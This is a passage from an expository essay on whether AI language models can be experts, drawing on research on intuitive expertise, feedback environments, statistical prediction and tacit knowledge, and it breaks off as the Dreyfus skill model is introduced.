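# Intelligence and practical expertise in AI systems: judgement, feedback from outcomes, and knowledge without experience

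## Intelligence, knowledge, expertise and judgement

A person who had read and remembered every medical textbook, but had never treated anyone, could probably name more diseases than a doctor who had treated thousands of patients and learned how they fared. Most people with chest pain would still want the doctor, although they might have trouble saying exactly what the doctor has that the other person lacks.

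Researchers disagree about whether AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can be experts in the sense that experienced doctors, forecasters or managers are. The models have been trained on more medical writing than a doctor could read in a lifetime, along with a great deal of law, chemistry and management, but they have not spent years working on a ward. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, and a fair amount of it arises because people use the words "intelligence", "knowledge", "expertise" and "judgement" almost interchangeably.

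### What the words mean

Intelligence is the general ability to learn, reason and solve unfamiliar problems. Psychologists use the word in much the same way. Linda Gottfredson's 1997 statement *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* describes it as a very general mental capability that is "not merely book learning". *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, gives a more exact definition. By this definition, if two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and go through the same amount of experience, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. High skill alone is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce it with hardly any intelligence. For example, a chess program can beat every human and be unable to do anything else.

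Knowledge is what a person or system can draw on: facts, explanations, methods. The textbook reader has plenty.

Expertise is the ability to perform reliably better than non-specialists on the real tasks of a field. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015), a review of the psychological research, defines it more narrowly as knowledge of one field, acquired through experience or training, that leads to superior and reproducible performance. The source of the knowledge matters for AI because, if the definition requires experience, anyone can rule out a machine without looking at what it does. It seems better to define expertise by performance and investigate its origin separately. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) takes a similar approach and treats expertise as a person's objective level of performance in a field, regardless of reputation.

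Reputation is a poor guide to performance. Larrick and Feiler cite early studies in which practising clinical psychologists diagnosed patients no better than psychology students did. Good reasoning does not guarantee good performance either. Their example is an astrologer who argues consistently, even eloquently, from the stars to human behaviour, but whose predictions are unrelated to what happens.

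Even among doctors, expertise is different from knowledge. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman asked doctors to diagnose skin diseases from a photograph, from a written list of everything visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Everything on the list was true, but only some of it was relevant to the diagnosis. Trainee doctors diagnosed more accurately when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list than with the photograph alone. Larrick and Feiler infer that the experienced doctors had a way of looking that led them to the relevant features, and that the list interfered with it.

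Expertise may not require unusual intelligence, though intelligence helps somewhat. The best-known evidence is a 1986 study of racetrack handicappers, people who work out which horse is likely to win. Ceci and Liker reported that expert and non-expert handicappers had almost the same average IQ (100.8 and 99.3), close to the population average. But the study included only 14 experts and 16 non-experts, and when Detterman and Spry reanalysed the data, they found that the experts with higher IQs picked more winners. The evidence from chess is firmer. Across 19 studies that Hambrick and colleagues discuss, the average correlation between mental ability and chess skill was 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Intelligence alone does not make someone a chess player, and chess skill does not carry over to unrelated tasks. Larrick and Feiler point out that being able to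 escape checkmate has no bearing on being able to detect fraud.

Judgement is choosing well among options when no rule or available check settles which is right. A superb typist has expertise but rarely needs judgement. A patient with no medical training may show excellent judgement in declining an operation that would give her a few more months of life but impose burdens she does not want to bear. In most professions, including nursing, expertise and judgement go together. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, contrast a novice nurse, who works through a checklist of vital signs and medication times, with an experienced one, who notices a change in a patient's breathing or colour before the monitors register it. They call this intuition. In their account, judgement takes over when the case is strange, the stakes are high, or a person has to evaluate work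 that someone or something else produced.

### The economists' narrower sense

Economists who write about AI often use "judgment" in a narrower sense. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) split a decision into prediction and judgment. Prediction uses available information to estimate the state of the world. Judgment is finding out what each possible action would be worth in each state.

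In symbols, a decision-maker chooses an action x, whose payoff u(x, θ) depends on an unknown state θ. A prediction s changes the odds of the various states, which the model writes as F(θ | s). The best action is the one with the highest average payoff under those odds:

max over x of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

The usual theory treats u as known. Agrawal and colleagues instead assume that someone has to spend time and effort working it out.

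Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. Some invented figures show why the distinction matters. Suppose the bank earns £1 on an honest payment and loses £190 on a fraudulent one, and a program estimates a 2% chance of fraud. Approving then loses £2.82 on average, so the bank should refuse if refusing an honest customer costs nothing. If refusing an honest customer costs £9 in lost goodwill, refusing loses £8.82 on average and the bank should approve, even though the prediction is the same. Similarly, a scan report that gives a mass in the liver a one-in-three chance of being malignant does not settle whether to do a biopsy.

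In their 2018 model, Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only humans could supply these payoffs. They made that assumption before chatbots could discuss at length how an unnecessary biopsy harms a patient. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), by the same three economists, divides the term again, into "payoff judgment", which is knowing which action to take in a given state, and "opportunity judgment", which is recognising a chance to start or improve something. Judgement in the ordinary sense includes both, as well as deciding which facts are relevant.

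### How a language model comes by what it knows

A language model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A large model has billions of weights, which store what it has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, describes how developers set the weights.

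In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text over billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly after each error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining is the stage most like reading every textbook, but the training text also includes case reports, post-mortems and doctors' memoirs, which describe the outcomes of many decisions that other people made.

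People then compare or rate the model's answers, and developers train it further to make the preferred answers more likely. This is one form of reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The score here records what a person thought of an answer, not what happened to anyone who followed it, and a rater can easily prefer advice that would have turned out badly.

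Another form of reinforcement learning bases the score on a check of the result. It suits verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked quickly and easily, often by a program. A computer can compare the answer to a sum with the correct one, or run code to see whether it works. Medicine has fewer such tasks. It may take five years to find out whether a treatment plan was right, and even then the patient might have recovered without it.

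The last source is information that arrives during use. The user's question, any attached documents, web search results and the model's own earlier replies make up the context, which is the text the model processes when it answers. Context can change an answer completely without changing the model's weights.

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Suppose a user points out that a model has got a dose wrong. The model can give the right dose for the rest of that conversation, because the correction is in its context. In a new conversation, the mistake is as likely as before, which has no close human parallel. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and describes a coding assistant that repeats an error on a company's software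 after a hundred corrections. The developer may collect such corrections and train a new version on them, so successive versions can improve, but only on the developer's timetable and only from the mistakes the developer hears about.

Many products work around this by saving notes from earlier conversations and putting them back into the context later, which would fix Tuesday's dose if the note were good. The forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* sets out the case that notes, search and very long contexts could be enough for any practical purpose, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. That may be right, though the dermatology experiment gives some reason for doubt, because the written list helped trainees but hindered specialists. That finding about human vision may not apply to a machine that works mostly in text.

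Researchers are also trying to make the weights themselves less fixed. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats weights as slow learning and context as fast learning, and improves both together. On reasoning tasks, this took as little as a third of the examples needed for reinforcement learning on the weights alone. Jiajun Fan and colleagues went further in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026). According to a commentary by Stephen Downes (2026), they gave a model a damaged copy of itself to repair, and larger models made better repairs. Repairing a fault that researchers introduced is still some way from learning, over years, which of one's diagnoses were wrong.

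### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about AI expertise often mix up whether the word "expert" fits a model, whether the model performs like an expert, and whether people should rely on it as they would on an expert. These questions can have different answers. Many people would have called the clinical psychologists in those early studies experts, but the psychologists did not perform like experts.

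Whether an AI system counts as an expert is a conceptual question, and answering it would not tell a hospital whose diagnoses are better. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) observes that "expert" shares a root with "experience", and that becoming an expert has traditionally required recognition by other people as well as personal accomplishment. The paper concludes that solving problems in roughly the way people do is not enough to make an AI system an expert. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) also deny that AI systems are experts, arguing that genuine expertise requires intellectual abilities that these systems do not show, however accurate their predictions. They allow that a person who has properly mastered an AI system can form a "hybrid" expert together with it.

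Performance has to be measured, and the result depends greatly on what one measures. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* found that leading systems matched or exceeded experts on standardised tests in subjects from law to graduate-level science. It also found an "evaluation gap": test results often seemed to overstate how useful a system was in practice, because tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. Models have improved a great deal since then, but higher test scores do not by themselves close this gap, and expertise as defined above concerns real tasks.

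Whether to rely on an AI system depends on who is asking and what other sources they have. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, separates expertise from epistemic authority. A source has epistemic authority for someone when its word gives that person good reason to believe something, because the source is better placed to know. An expert must surpass most people in a field, whereas an authority need only be well ahead of the person asking. A second-year medical student is not an expert but may still be the best medical authority aboard an aeroplane. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, Opacity, and Trust in AI Systems*, objects to the argument that AI systems and human experts deserve the same trust because they are equally opaque to laypeople. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to show only that AI can be a source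 of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They seem right on this narrow point, which means that someone can deny that a model is an expert and still consult it.

### Four views of what expertise requires

One view is that expertise comes from feedback on past judgements, provided the feedback is prompt and accurate enough to learn from. If this is right, models will be strong where results are quick and clear, and much weaker where results come late or never reach the people who train the models.

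Another view is that expertise lies in belonging to a community of practitioners who work together, share standards and hold one another to account. If that is correct, models should talk like professionals and produce respectable routine work, but make mistakes where the job depends on things that practitioners learn from one another and seldom write down.

A third view is that enough intelligence and broad knowledge can substitute for experience. If so, each more capable generation of models should do better across the professions, including in fields where it received no training on outcomes.

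On the remaining view, experience matters, but a machine can gain its own by acting, receiving a score and adjusting. Machines would then become expert in fields where people can build a practice setting with a trustworthy score, and make little progress elsewhere.

All four predict that models will do well at mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and there is a vast amount of written material, so success there does little to show which is right. They differ most on work such as managing a company or planning a long course of treatment, where results come slowly and depend partly on luck.

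## The view that expertise comes from feedback on past judgements

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began working together expecting to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments that showed errors in people's intuitive judgements, as part of a school of research called "heuristics and biases". Klein belonged to a rival school, "naturalistic decision making", whose members study experienced people at work and often admire their judgement. After several years, the two reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they agreed about most things. They concluded that an experienced person's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to learn from and the person has had a real chance to learn its regularities. Years in the job do not make up for the lack of either condition.

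They use "intuition" to mean a judgement that comes to mind without the person knowing what prompted it. Much expert work is slower, but the two conditions seem to matter there too, because someone who reasons carefully from a pattern that does not exist will still get the wrong answer.

### Fire commanders and chess players

Klein's confidence in experts came largely from studying firefighters. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, 1988) interviewed 26 fire officers, who had 23 years' experience on average, about difficult incidents they had attended. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. They found signs that the officer had compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of these points. At 127 of them, the officer had recognised the situation as a familiar type and done what usually works for that type.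 The officers often did not feel they had made a decision, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives.

Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. The officer recognises the kind of fire, and a usual response comes to mind. He imagines carrying it out in this building. If it seems likely to work, he does it, and if he sees a problem, he changes the plan. He moves on to another option only if he cannot fix the first.

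In one incident, an officer led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the source of the fire at the back and turned a hose on it. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He did not know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the heat, noise and effect of the water did not fit together as they had in the fires he knew.

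The interviews relied on memory and were meant to study how officers decided, not whether they decided correctly. Some of the decisions were mistakes. In one incident, a fire at an oil pumping station burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local officers had dealt with. This time they did stop to confer, often for hours, and eventually they brought in consultants. The quick recognition in the other incidents seems to have depended on having seen similar fires before.

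Chess players learn patterns in much the same way. Larrick and Feiler describe experiments in which chess masters looked briefly at a board and then recalled where the pieces had been. The masters did much better than novices when the position came from a real game, but no better when the pieces were placed at random, so their general memory was not unusually good. Chase and Simon, who ran the experiments, estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn.

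This research is one source of the popular claim that expertise takes 10,000 hours. Larrick and Feiler point out that some players have become grandmasters in about 3,000, and that researchers arrived at the larger figure by counting the hours of people who had succeeded. People with less talent may have given up earlier. Easy repetition also stops helping after a while. The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that the highest levels require "deliberate practice", which means working on a specific, unfamiliar task that is relevant to future challenges. Someone who plays tennis only against beginners will probably stop improving long before 10,000 hours.

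### The two conditions

Kahneman had learned to distrust intuition as a young man. In the mid-1950s he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, using field tests and an interview, and each time he formed a strong sense of how the candidate would do. Figures from the training school then showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Even after seeing the figures, he still felt that he knew the candidates, and he later called this the "illusion of validity".

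Kahneman and Klein explain both the fire officers and the army assessors using the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. This can work only if the environment contains cues that reliably indicate what will happen next, which Kahneman and Klein call validity. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

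Burning buildings have fairly high validity, because there are probably early signs that a floor is about to give way. Share prices have almost none, because if public information reliably showed that a share was going to rise, traders would already have bought it and pushed up the price. A valid environment can still involve a lot of luck. A good poker player loses many hands, but some bets are better than others, and a player can learn to tell them apart.

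People can learn cues they cannot describe. Kahneman and Klein discuss neonatal intensive care nurses who could detect dangerous infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how. Researchers questioned them closely about particular cases and drew up a list of signs, including some that had not appeared in the nursing or medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then used the list to teach new nurses.

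According to Kahneman and Klein, people have no inner signal that distinguishes an intuition based on skill from one based on a crude rule of thumb, so feeling sure does not show that an intuition is skilled. Confidence depends a good deal on how well the evidence fits together, so weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make a person very confident. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment in which Stuart Oskamp gave people more and more information from a case study. As they read on, the gap between their estimated and actual accuracy widened. Larrick and Feiler write that when people say they are 90% sure of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time.

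Some professionals do know their limits. Klein's examples are weather forecasters and engineers, who tend to refuse questions outside their own area. Kahneman and Klein connect this with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. If they are right, good feedback teaches people the limits of their skill as well as the skill itself.

### Fields with and without real experts

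In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) suggested that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different jobs. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while researchers on thinking and memory had mostly studied experts on things that change little, such as physicists.

Shanteau found evidence of expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors, among others. He found poor performance in experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, doctors and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for professionals to be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. For example,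 an auditor may be good at checking money owed to a company but much worse at noticing fraud, and a financial analyst who can tell whether a company will do well may be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced.

The lists fit the feedback view but do not prove it, because grain inspectors get better feedback than psychiatrists and grain is also more predictable than people. It is hard to tell how much each difference contributes. Weather forecasters are a more impressive case, because weather is complex. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, discuss a study of forecasters at the US National Weather Service whose own judgements, for certain kinds of weather, were more accurate than the statistical methods available in the 1980s. The forecasters could consult those methods, and they received detailed feedback. They were also well calibrated,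 which means their stated confidence matched how often they were right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, also list professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as well calibrated.

But plentiful feedback is not always enough. Wright and colleagues describe a study of blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week. When asked how often certain types of hand come up, the dealers were no better calibrated than anyone else. The researchers who ran the study thought the dealers, whose job doesn't require them to predict anything, had no reason to watch the hands closely.

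### Kind and wicked environments

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of a doctor in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was famous for spotting typhoid before other doctors could. He felt patients' tongues, and his predictions came true because he was carrying typhoid from one patient to the next on his hands.

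Robin Hogarth calls an environment like this "wicked", because its feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a "kind" environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and links each outcome to the judgement it tests. The 2015 paper makes the distinction more exact by comparing the cases a person learns from with the cases where they later apply the lesson. The environment is kind if the two sets match apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically.

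The paper's example is a manager who hires people using a test. If she hires only candidates who score above 10, she never finds out how the others would have done. If she gives her hires excellent mentors, they may do well because of the mentors, and the test will look better than it is. If the local university lowers its admission standards without her knowing, what she learned from earlier graduates may not apply to new ones. The "hot stove" effect is a different problem. A manager who tries a new process and gets a bad result may never try it again, and so never discover that the first result was bad luck.

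### How many cases a person needs

Even a perfectly kind environment may provide too few cases to learn from. Suppose that 50% of company takeovers succeed overall, but 60% succeed when the founder of the acquired company agrees to stay on. Someone might have to see many takeovers to notice the difference.

Statisticians usually ask for two safeguards. If the sign makes no difference, there should be only a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it does (5% significance). If it does make this much difference, there should be an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power). The number of cases needed in each group is then roughly:

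n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two safeguards. The middle part measures how much luck affects the results, and the bottom part is the square of the difference. So the person needs about 385 cases with the sign and 385 without it, or 770 in total.

A weather forecaster looking for a sign of the same strength, such as a wind direction that raises the chance of rain from 50% to 60%, gets one case a day. If the wind blows from that direction half the time, she has enough cases in a little over two years. An executive who makes four acquisitions a year would need about 190 years to get as many. He also has to wait a few years after each acquisition to see how it went.

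Stronger signs take far fewer cases to learn. If the founder's staying raised the success rate from 50% to 90%, about 17 cases of each kind would be enough, and the executive could collect those in eight or nine years. So an executive can learn the obvious signs from experience but not the weaker ones, and most of the useful signs in business are probably weak.

The calculation slightly understates how much people can learn, because it counts each case as one success or failure. A fire officer gets many results from a single fire. One officer in Klein's study turned a hose on what he thought was the source of a fire and looked for the white smoke that appears when a fire is going out. After about 30 seconds without any, he began to worry that he had the wrong place. A takeover also produces early results, but a poor first quarter is much harder to interpret. On the other hand, the calculation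 assumes that the person remembers every case correctly, which nobody does.

The example so far assumes that the executive sees equal numbers of both kinds of takeover. But if he believes that founders matter, he will mostly buy companies whose founders are staying. If these make up 90% of his acquisitions, he has few of the other kind to compare them with, and he would need about 2,170 acquisitions in total, which would take more than 540 years. If he never buys a company whose founder is leaving, he can never find out whether founders matter.

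A worse problem is that his records leave out the companies he turned down. He will probably buy a company whose founder is leaving only if everything else about it looks excellent. Suppose these exceptional companies succeed 60% of the time, the same rate as the companies he buys whose founders are staying. The founder's departure will then appear to be useless as a sign, and he could make 10,000 acquisitions and still get the wrong answer.

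Selection can also make people think they have skill when they have none. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) describe a model in which people act on their judgements and then see only the results of those actions. They found that people would learn, and keep, too much confidence in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions. For example, if 70 of every 100 applicants for a job would do well, a manager who hires 20 of them at random can expect about 14 to succeed. She sees plenty of good employees, but not that most of the people she rejected would have been good as well.

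One of their examples is a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well, and gives those customers better service. They do tip better, but perhaps only because of the service. He could test his judgement by giving some of the promising customers poor service and some of the others good service, but if his judgement is sound, he will lose money. An executive who wanted to test his judgement would have to buy some companies that he expected to fail, and his shareholders might reasonably object.

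Kahneman and Klein partly disagree about whether executives should trust their intuitions. Interviewed by McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that big decisions such as acquisitions are not made in high-validity environments, but that they have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman was more worried about overconfidence. He thought that companies tend to promote people who took risks and were lucky, and that everybody, including the lucky person, then believes in hindsight that the decision was wise. The small number of such decisions supports Kahneman's view, at least when the signs are weak. Being right about three acquisitions out of four is very weak evidence of skill, since a person tossing a coin would do at least that well about 31% of the time.

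### Long experience without skill

Philip Tetlock's study of political experts is the best-known test of experienced people in a field with poor feedback. Over about 20 years, he collected 82,361 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on political and economic events for a living. Most had doctorates, and they averaged 12 years of experience. He asked them about specific outcomes so that he could compare their estimates with what happened.

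He scored the forecasts on calibration and on discrimination, which rewards a forecaster for giving high probabilities to things that happen and low probabilities to things that do not. Both scores are necessary because, as the summary *Expert Political Judgment* explains, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by hedging and still tell nobody anything useful.

The experts did barely better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes a 33% chance. Those with more years of experience did no better than those with fewer. The experts did beat Berkeley undergraduates, so knowing something about the subject helped. But Kahneman and Klein report that they were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained people who read newspapers. In *How Expert Are the Experts?* (1981), Armstrong had already argued from dozens of studies that expertise beyond a minimal level does little to make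 forecasts more accurate.

Kahneman and Klein blame the environment, and say that long-term political forecasting is impossible. That may be too strong for politics in general, because the volunteers known as superforecasters have since done much better than their peers in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The shortage of cases is another likely reason. A specialist in one country's politics may see three or four changes of government in 12 years, no two of them much alike. Before Tetlock, hardly anybody checked experts' forecasts against outcomes, so an expert who had been wrong could also remember having been nearly right.

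Thinking style did make a difference. In a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock's 2005 book about the study, LeCompte explains that open-minded and self-critical experts, whom Tetlock called foxes, consistently did better than hedgehogs, who held firmly to one doctrine and predicted too much change. This is a slight problem for the feedback view, because both groups had much the same feedback available. Foxes may have made better use of it, but the study does not show that they did.

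### Simple formulas that beat experienced people

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the predictions of experienced people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The predictions included whether a student would succeed academically or a patient would become violent. Such a formula takes a few facts about a person, gives each one a weight and adds them up. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though the clinicians had all the information the formulas used and more.

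Other researchers have since repeated the comparison many times. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Grove and colleagues (2000), which covered 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the people did better in 8, and in the other 65 there was no real difference. The formulas did this well even though they could often be worked out on paper and the people had training and years of experience.

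Kahneman and Klein do not think this makes the clinicians incompetent. The studies produced no clear cases in which clinicians missed a strong sign that a formula used. The formulas did well because they used weak signs, which are hard for a person to detect, and used them the same way every time. A statistician with 770 records can detect a sign that raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, which an executive will not notice over a career.

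Consistency can make judgements more accurate. In a study published in 1970, Lewis Goldberg gave 29 clinicians the results of a personality test and asked them to judge whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Other people had already diagnosed the 861 patients independently. For each clinician, Goldberg worked out a formula that imitated how that clinician weighed the test's 11 scales. He then compared the clinicians with their formulas on new cases. The formulas almost always did better than the clinicians they imitated.

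This is surprising because Goldberg fitted these formulas to the clinicians' opinions, not to the correct diagnoses, so no formula could contain information about the test that its clinician lacked. Its only advantage was that it gave the same answer to the same case, whereas a clinician might judge a patient psychotic one day and neurotic another. Einhorn and Hogarth mention even cruder formulas, which give every fact equal weight and also beat clinical judgement. So part of the formulas' success comes from consistency rather than from learning from outcomes.

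The formulas have limits, as Klein's school rightly points out. They require someone to choose the right facts to put in, a clear way to measure success, a large number of similar cases, and conditions that don't change too much. A formula for predicting infections in babies would have missed some of the best signs until the nurses noticed them, and a formula for house fires would probably not include how quiet the house was.

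Even so, the formulas are a serious difficulty for the view that expertise comes from feedback on one's own judgements. A formula has no experience of treating patients. Somebody fitted it to a table of results, and it did at least as well as experienced people in 128 of Grove's 136 studies. The outcomes seem to matter more than having lived through them. Language models, which have not lived through anything, could therefore gain expertise from outcomes, provided that people recorded them and the records reached the model in training.

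The records may have the same gaps as personal experience. Hogarth and colleagues point out that journalists looking for what makes a business succeed study successful ones and leave out the failures. A model that has read all the resulting books and articles has far more cases than any executive, but those cases still leave out most of the companies that did the same things and went bankrupt.

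## The view that expertise needs taking part in a practice

Many philosophers and sociologists would deny that a model could become an expert by reading, even if the records had no gaps and covered bankrupt companies as well as successful ones. In their view, experts learn much of what they know by working alongside people who are already good at the job, and much of it is never written down.

Aristotle made an early version of this argument in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He observed that young people can become excellent geometers but do not seem to have practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to act. A clever teenager can completely grasp the abstractions of geometry, but acting well depends on particulars, which people come to know through years of experience. He added that on subjects that rest on experience, the young use the right words without real conviction, a criticism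 that could also be made of chatbots.

In one of Aristotle's examples, someone who knows that light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, will do a patient less good than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. This is a good argument against relying on general principles, but a language model has also read particular facts like the one about chicken. Aristotle expected experience to take a long time because a person meets particular cases one at a time, and he had no reason to consider a reader with access to millions of case reports. His account also has a moral part, which reading does not obviously supply. He thought practical wisdom requires good goals as well as cleverness, which is skill at reaching any goal, good or bad.

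### Knowing how and knowing that

The modern debate began with the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who argued in the 1940s that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it. He imagined a strong chess player telling a weak one every rule and tactical tip he could think of. The weak player might memorise them all and still play stupidly, because he would not know when to use each one.

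Ryle's main argument is a regress. Suppose that acting intelligently always means first considering some truth about how to act. A person can also consider truths intelligently or stupidly, and picking an irrelevant one would be stupid. So the person would first have to consider another truth, about which truths to consider, and before that another, and would never act. Ryle concluded that intelligent action cannot always depend on consulting facts beforehand.

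In *Knowing How* (2001), the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reply that people often use facts without first considering them. Someone who opens a door uses the knowledge that turning the handle opens it, without stopping to think about it. If that is right, the regress never starts. On their account, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride, so knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They add that knowing how can outlast the ability, since a pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play.

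Stanley and Williamson's reply to the regress seems sound, but it does not show that someone can learn to cycle by reading about it. A person could watch a cyclist, be told correctly "that is a way for you to ride", and still be unable to ride. Stanley and Williamson therefore require the rider to think of that way of riding in a "practical" manner, which critics suspect is just what Ryle meant by know-how.

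Neither side's position rules out a skilled machine. Ryle's argument poses a problem for the "expert systems" of the 1980s, which worked by looking up rules that programmers had collected from human experts. It poses much less of a problem for a language model, which produces grammatical English without looking up rules of grammar. If skill is a disposition to act well, as Ryle thought, a machine could have one.

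### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up his own view in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is the bicycle. A rider who starts to tip over steers towards the side she is falling to, along a curve that is sharper the more she tips and gentler the faster she is going. For small angles, the rule is roughly:

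1/r = gθ / v²

Here r is the radius of the curve, g is the acceleration due to gravity, θ is the angle of tipping in radians and v is the speed. At 3 metres per second, a rider who tips by three degrees must follow a circle of radius about 18 metres. At twice that speed, the radius is about 70 metres. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help them ride.

Polanyi thought that science and medicine depend on the same kind of knowledge, and that students learn it from a master's example. He described a medical student who looks at chest X-rays while a specialist discusses them. At first the student can see only the heart, the ribs and some blotches, and suspects the specialist of making things up. After some weeks of looking and listening, the student starts to see the lungs.

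The sociologist Harry Collins thinks Polanyi's examples mix up several things, and in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he separates three kinds of tacit knowledge. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance a bicycle, depends on how human bodies and brains work. Collins sees no reason why a machine should not balance a bicycle too, since a fast enough computer could apply the formula for balancing. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but have not, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or do not realise anyone else needs it. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and a person picks it up by living or working among its members. Riding a bicycle in traffic depends on this kind, because riders need to know what drivers in that city expect of one another.

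Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, illustrate relational tacit knowledge with an early type of gas laser. Scientists who tried to build one from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, on the bench, and the laser did not work. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. This kept one of the wires short, which turned out to be essential. People could build a working laser this way without knowing why it worked, and the explanation only later became available for anyone to read.

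If Collins is right about the three kinds of tacit knowledge, each poses a different obstacle for a language model. Somatic knowledge is a problem for engineers. A model can learn relational knowledge once somebody writes it down, though a fast-moving field will always have some that nobody has written down yet. Collective knowledge is the difficult case, because Collins thinks no list of facts can replace membership of the group.

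In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, the philosopher Céline Budding (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in another sense. She takes her definition from the philosopher Martin Davies, for whom tacit knowledge does not require a stored rule but does require more than behaviour that happens to fit one. Suppose a network completes many different sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". It has tacit knowledge only if one internal structure is responsible for all those answers, rather than a separate memory of each sentence. Davies also requires the inputs to have meanings and to share some feature that leads the network to treat them alike. He doubted that neural networks could meet this last requirement, because a network represents the same word slightly differently in each context. Budding relaxes this requirement, arguing that it is enough for a model to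 represent inputs with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers.

A researcher can test whether a model's answers depend on one shared structure or on many memorised sentences by changing the structure and seeing which answers change. In 2022, Meng and colleagues altered a small part of GPT-J, an early language model, so that it gave Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Its answers to differently worded questions about the tower usually changed too, while its answers about unrelated things mostly stayed the same. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over or affected other facts. Another team also found that changing different parts of the network could work about as well, so Meng and colleagues may not have found where the model stored the fact.

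The experiment is good evidence against the idea that a model can only repeat sentences. But the Eiffel Tower's location is written in guidebooks, and the model's knowledge of it is tacit only in the sense that nobody can read it off the weights. Polanyi was interested in what the specialist sees in the X-ray but cannot explain. Budding's argument makes it more plausible that a network could store that kind of knowledge, but not that it could learn it from text.

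### From rules to intuition

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, proposed a model of how people acquire such knowledge. In this model, which Rousse and Scapini defend, a learner, such as someone learning to drive, goes through five stages.

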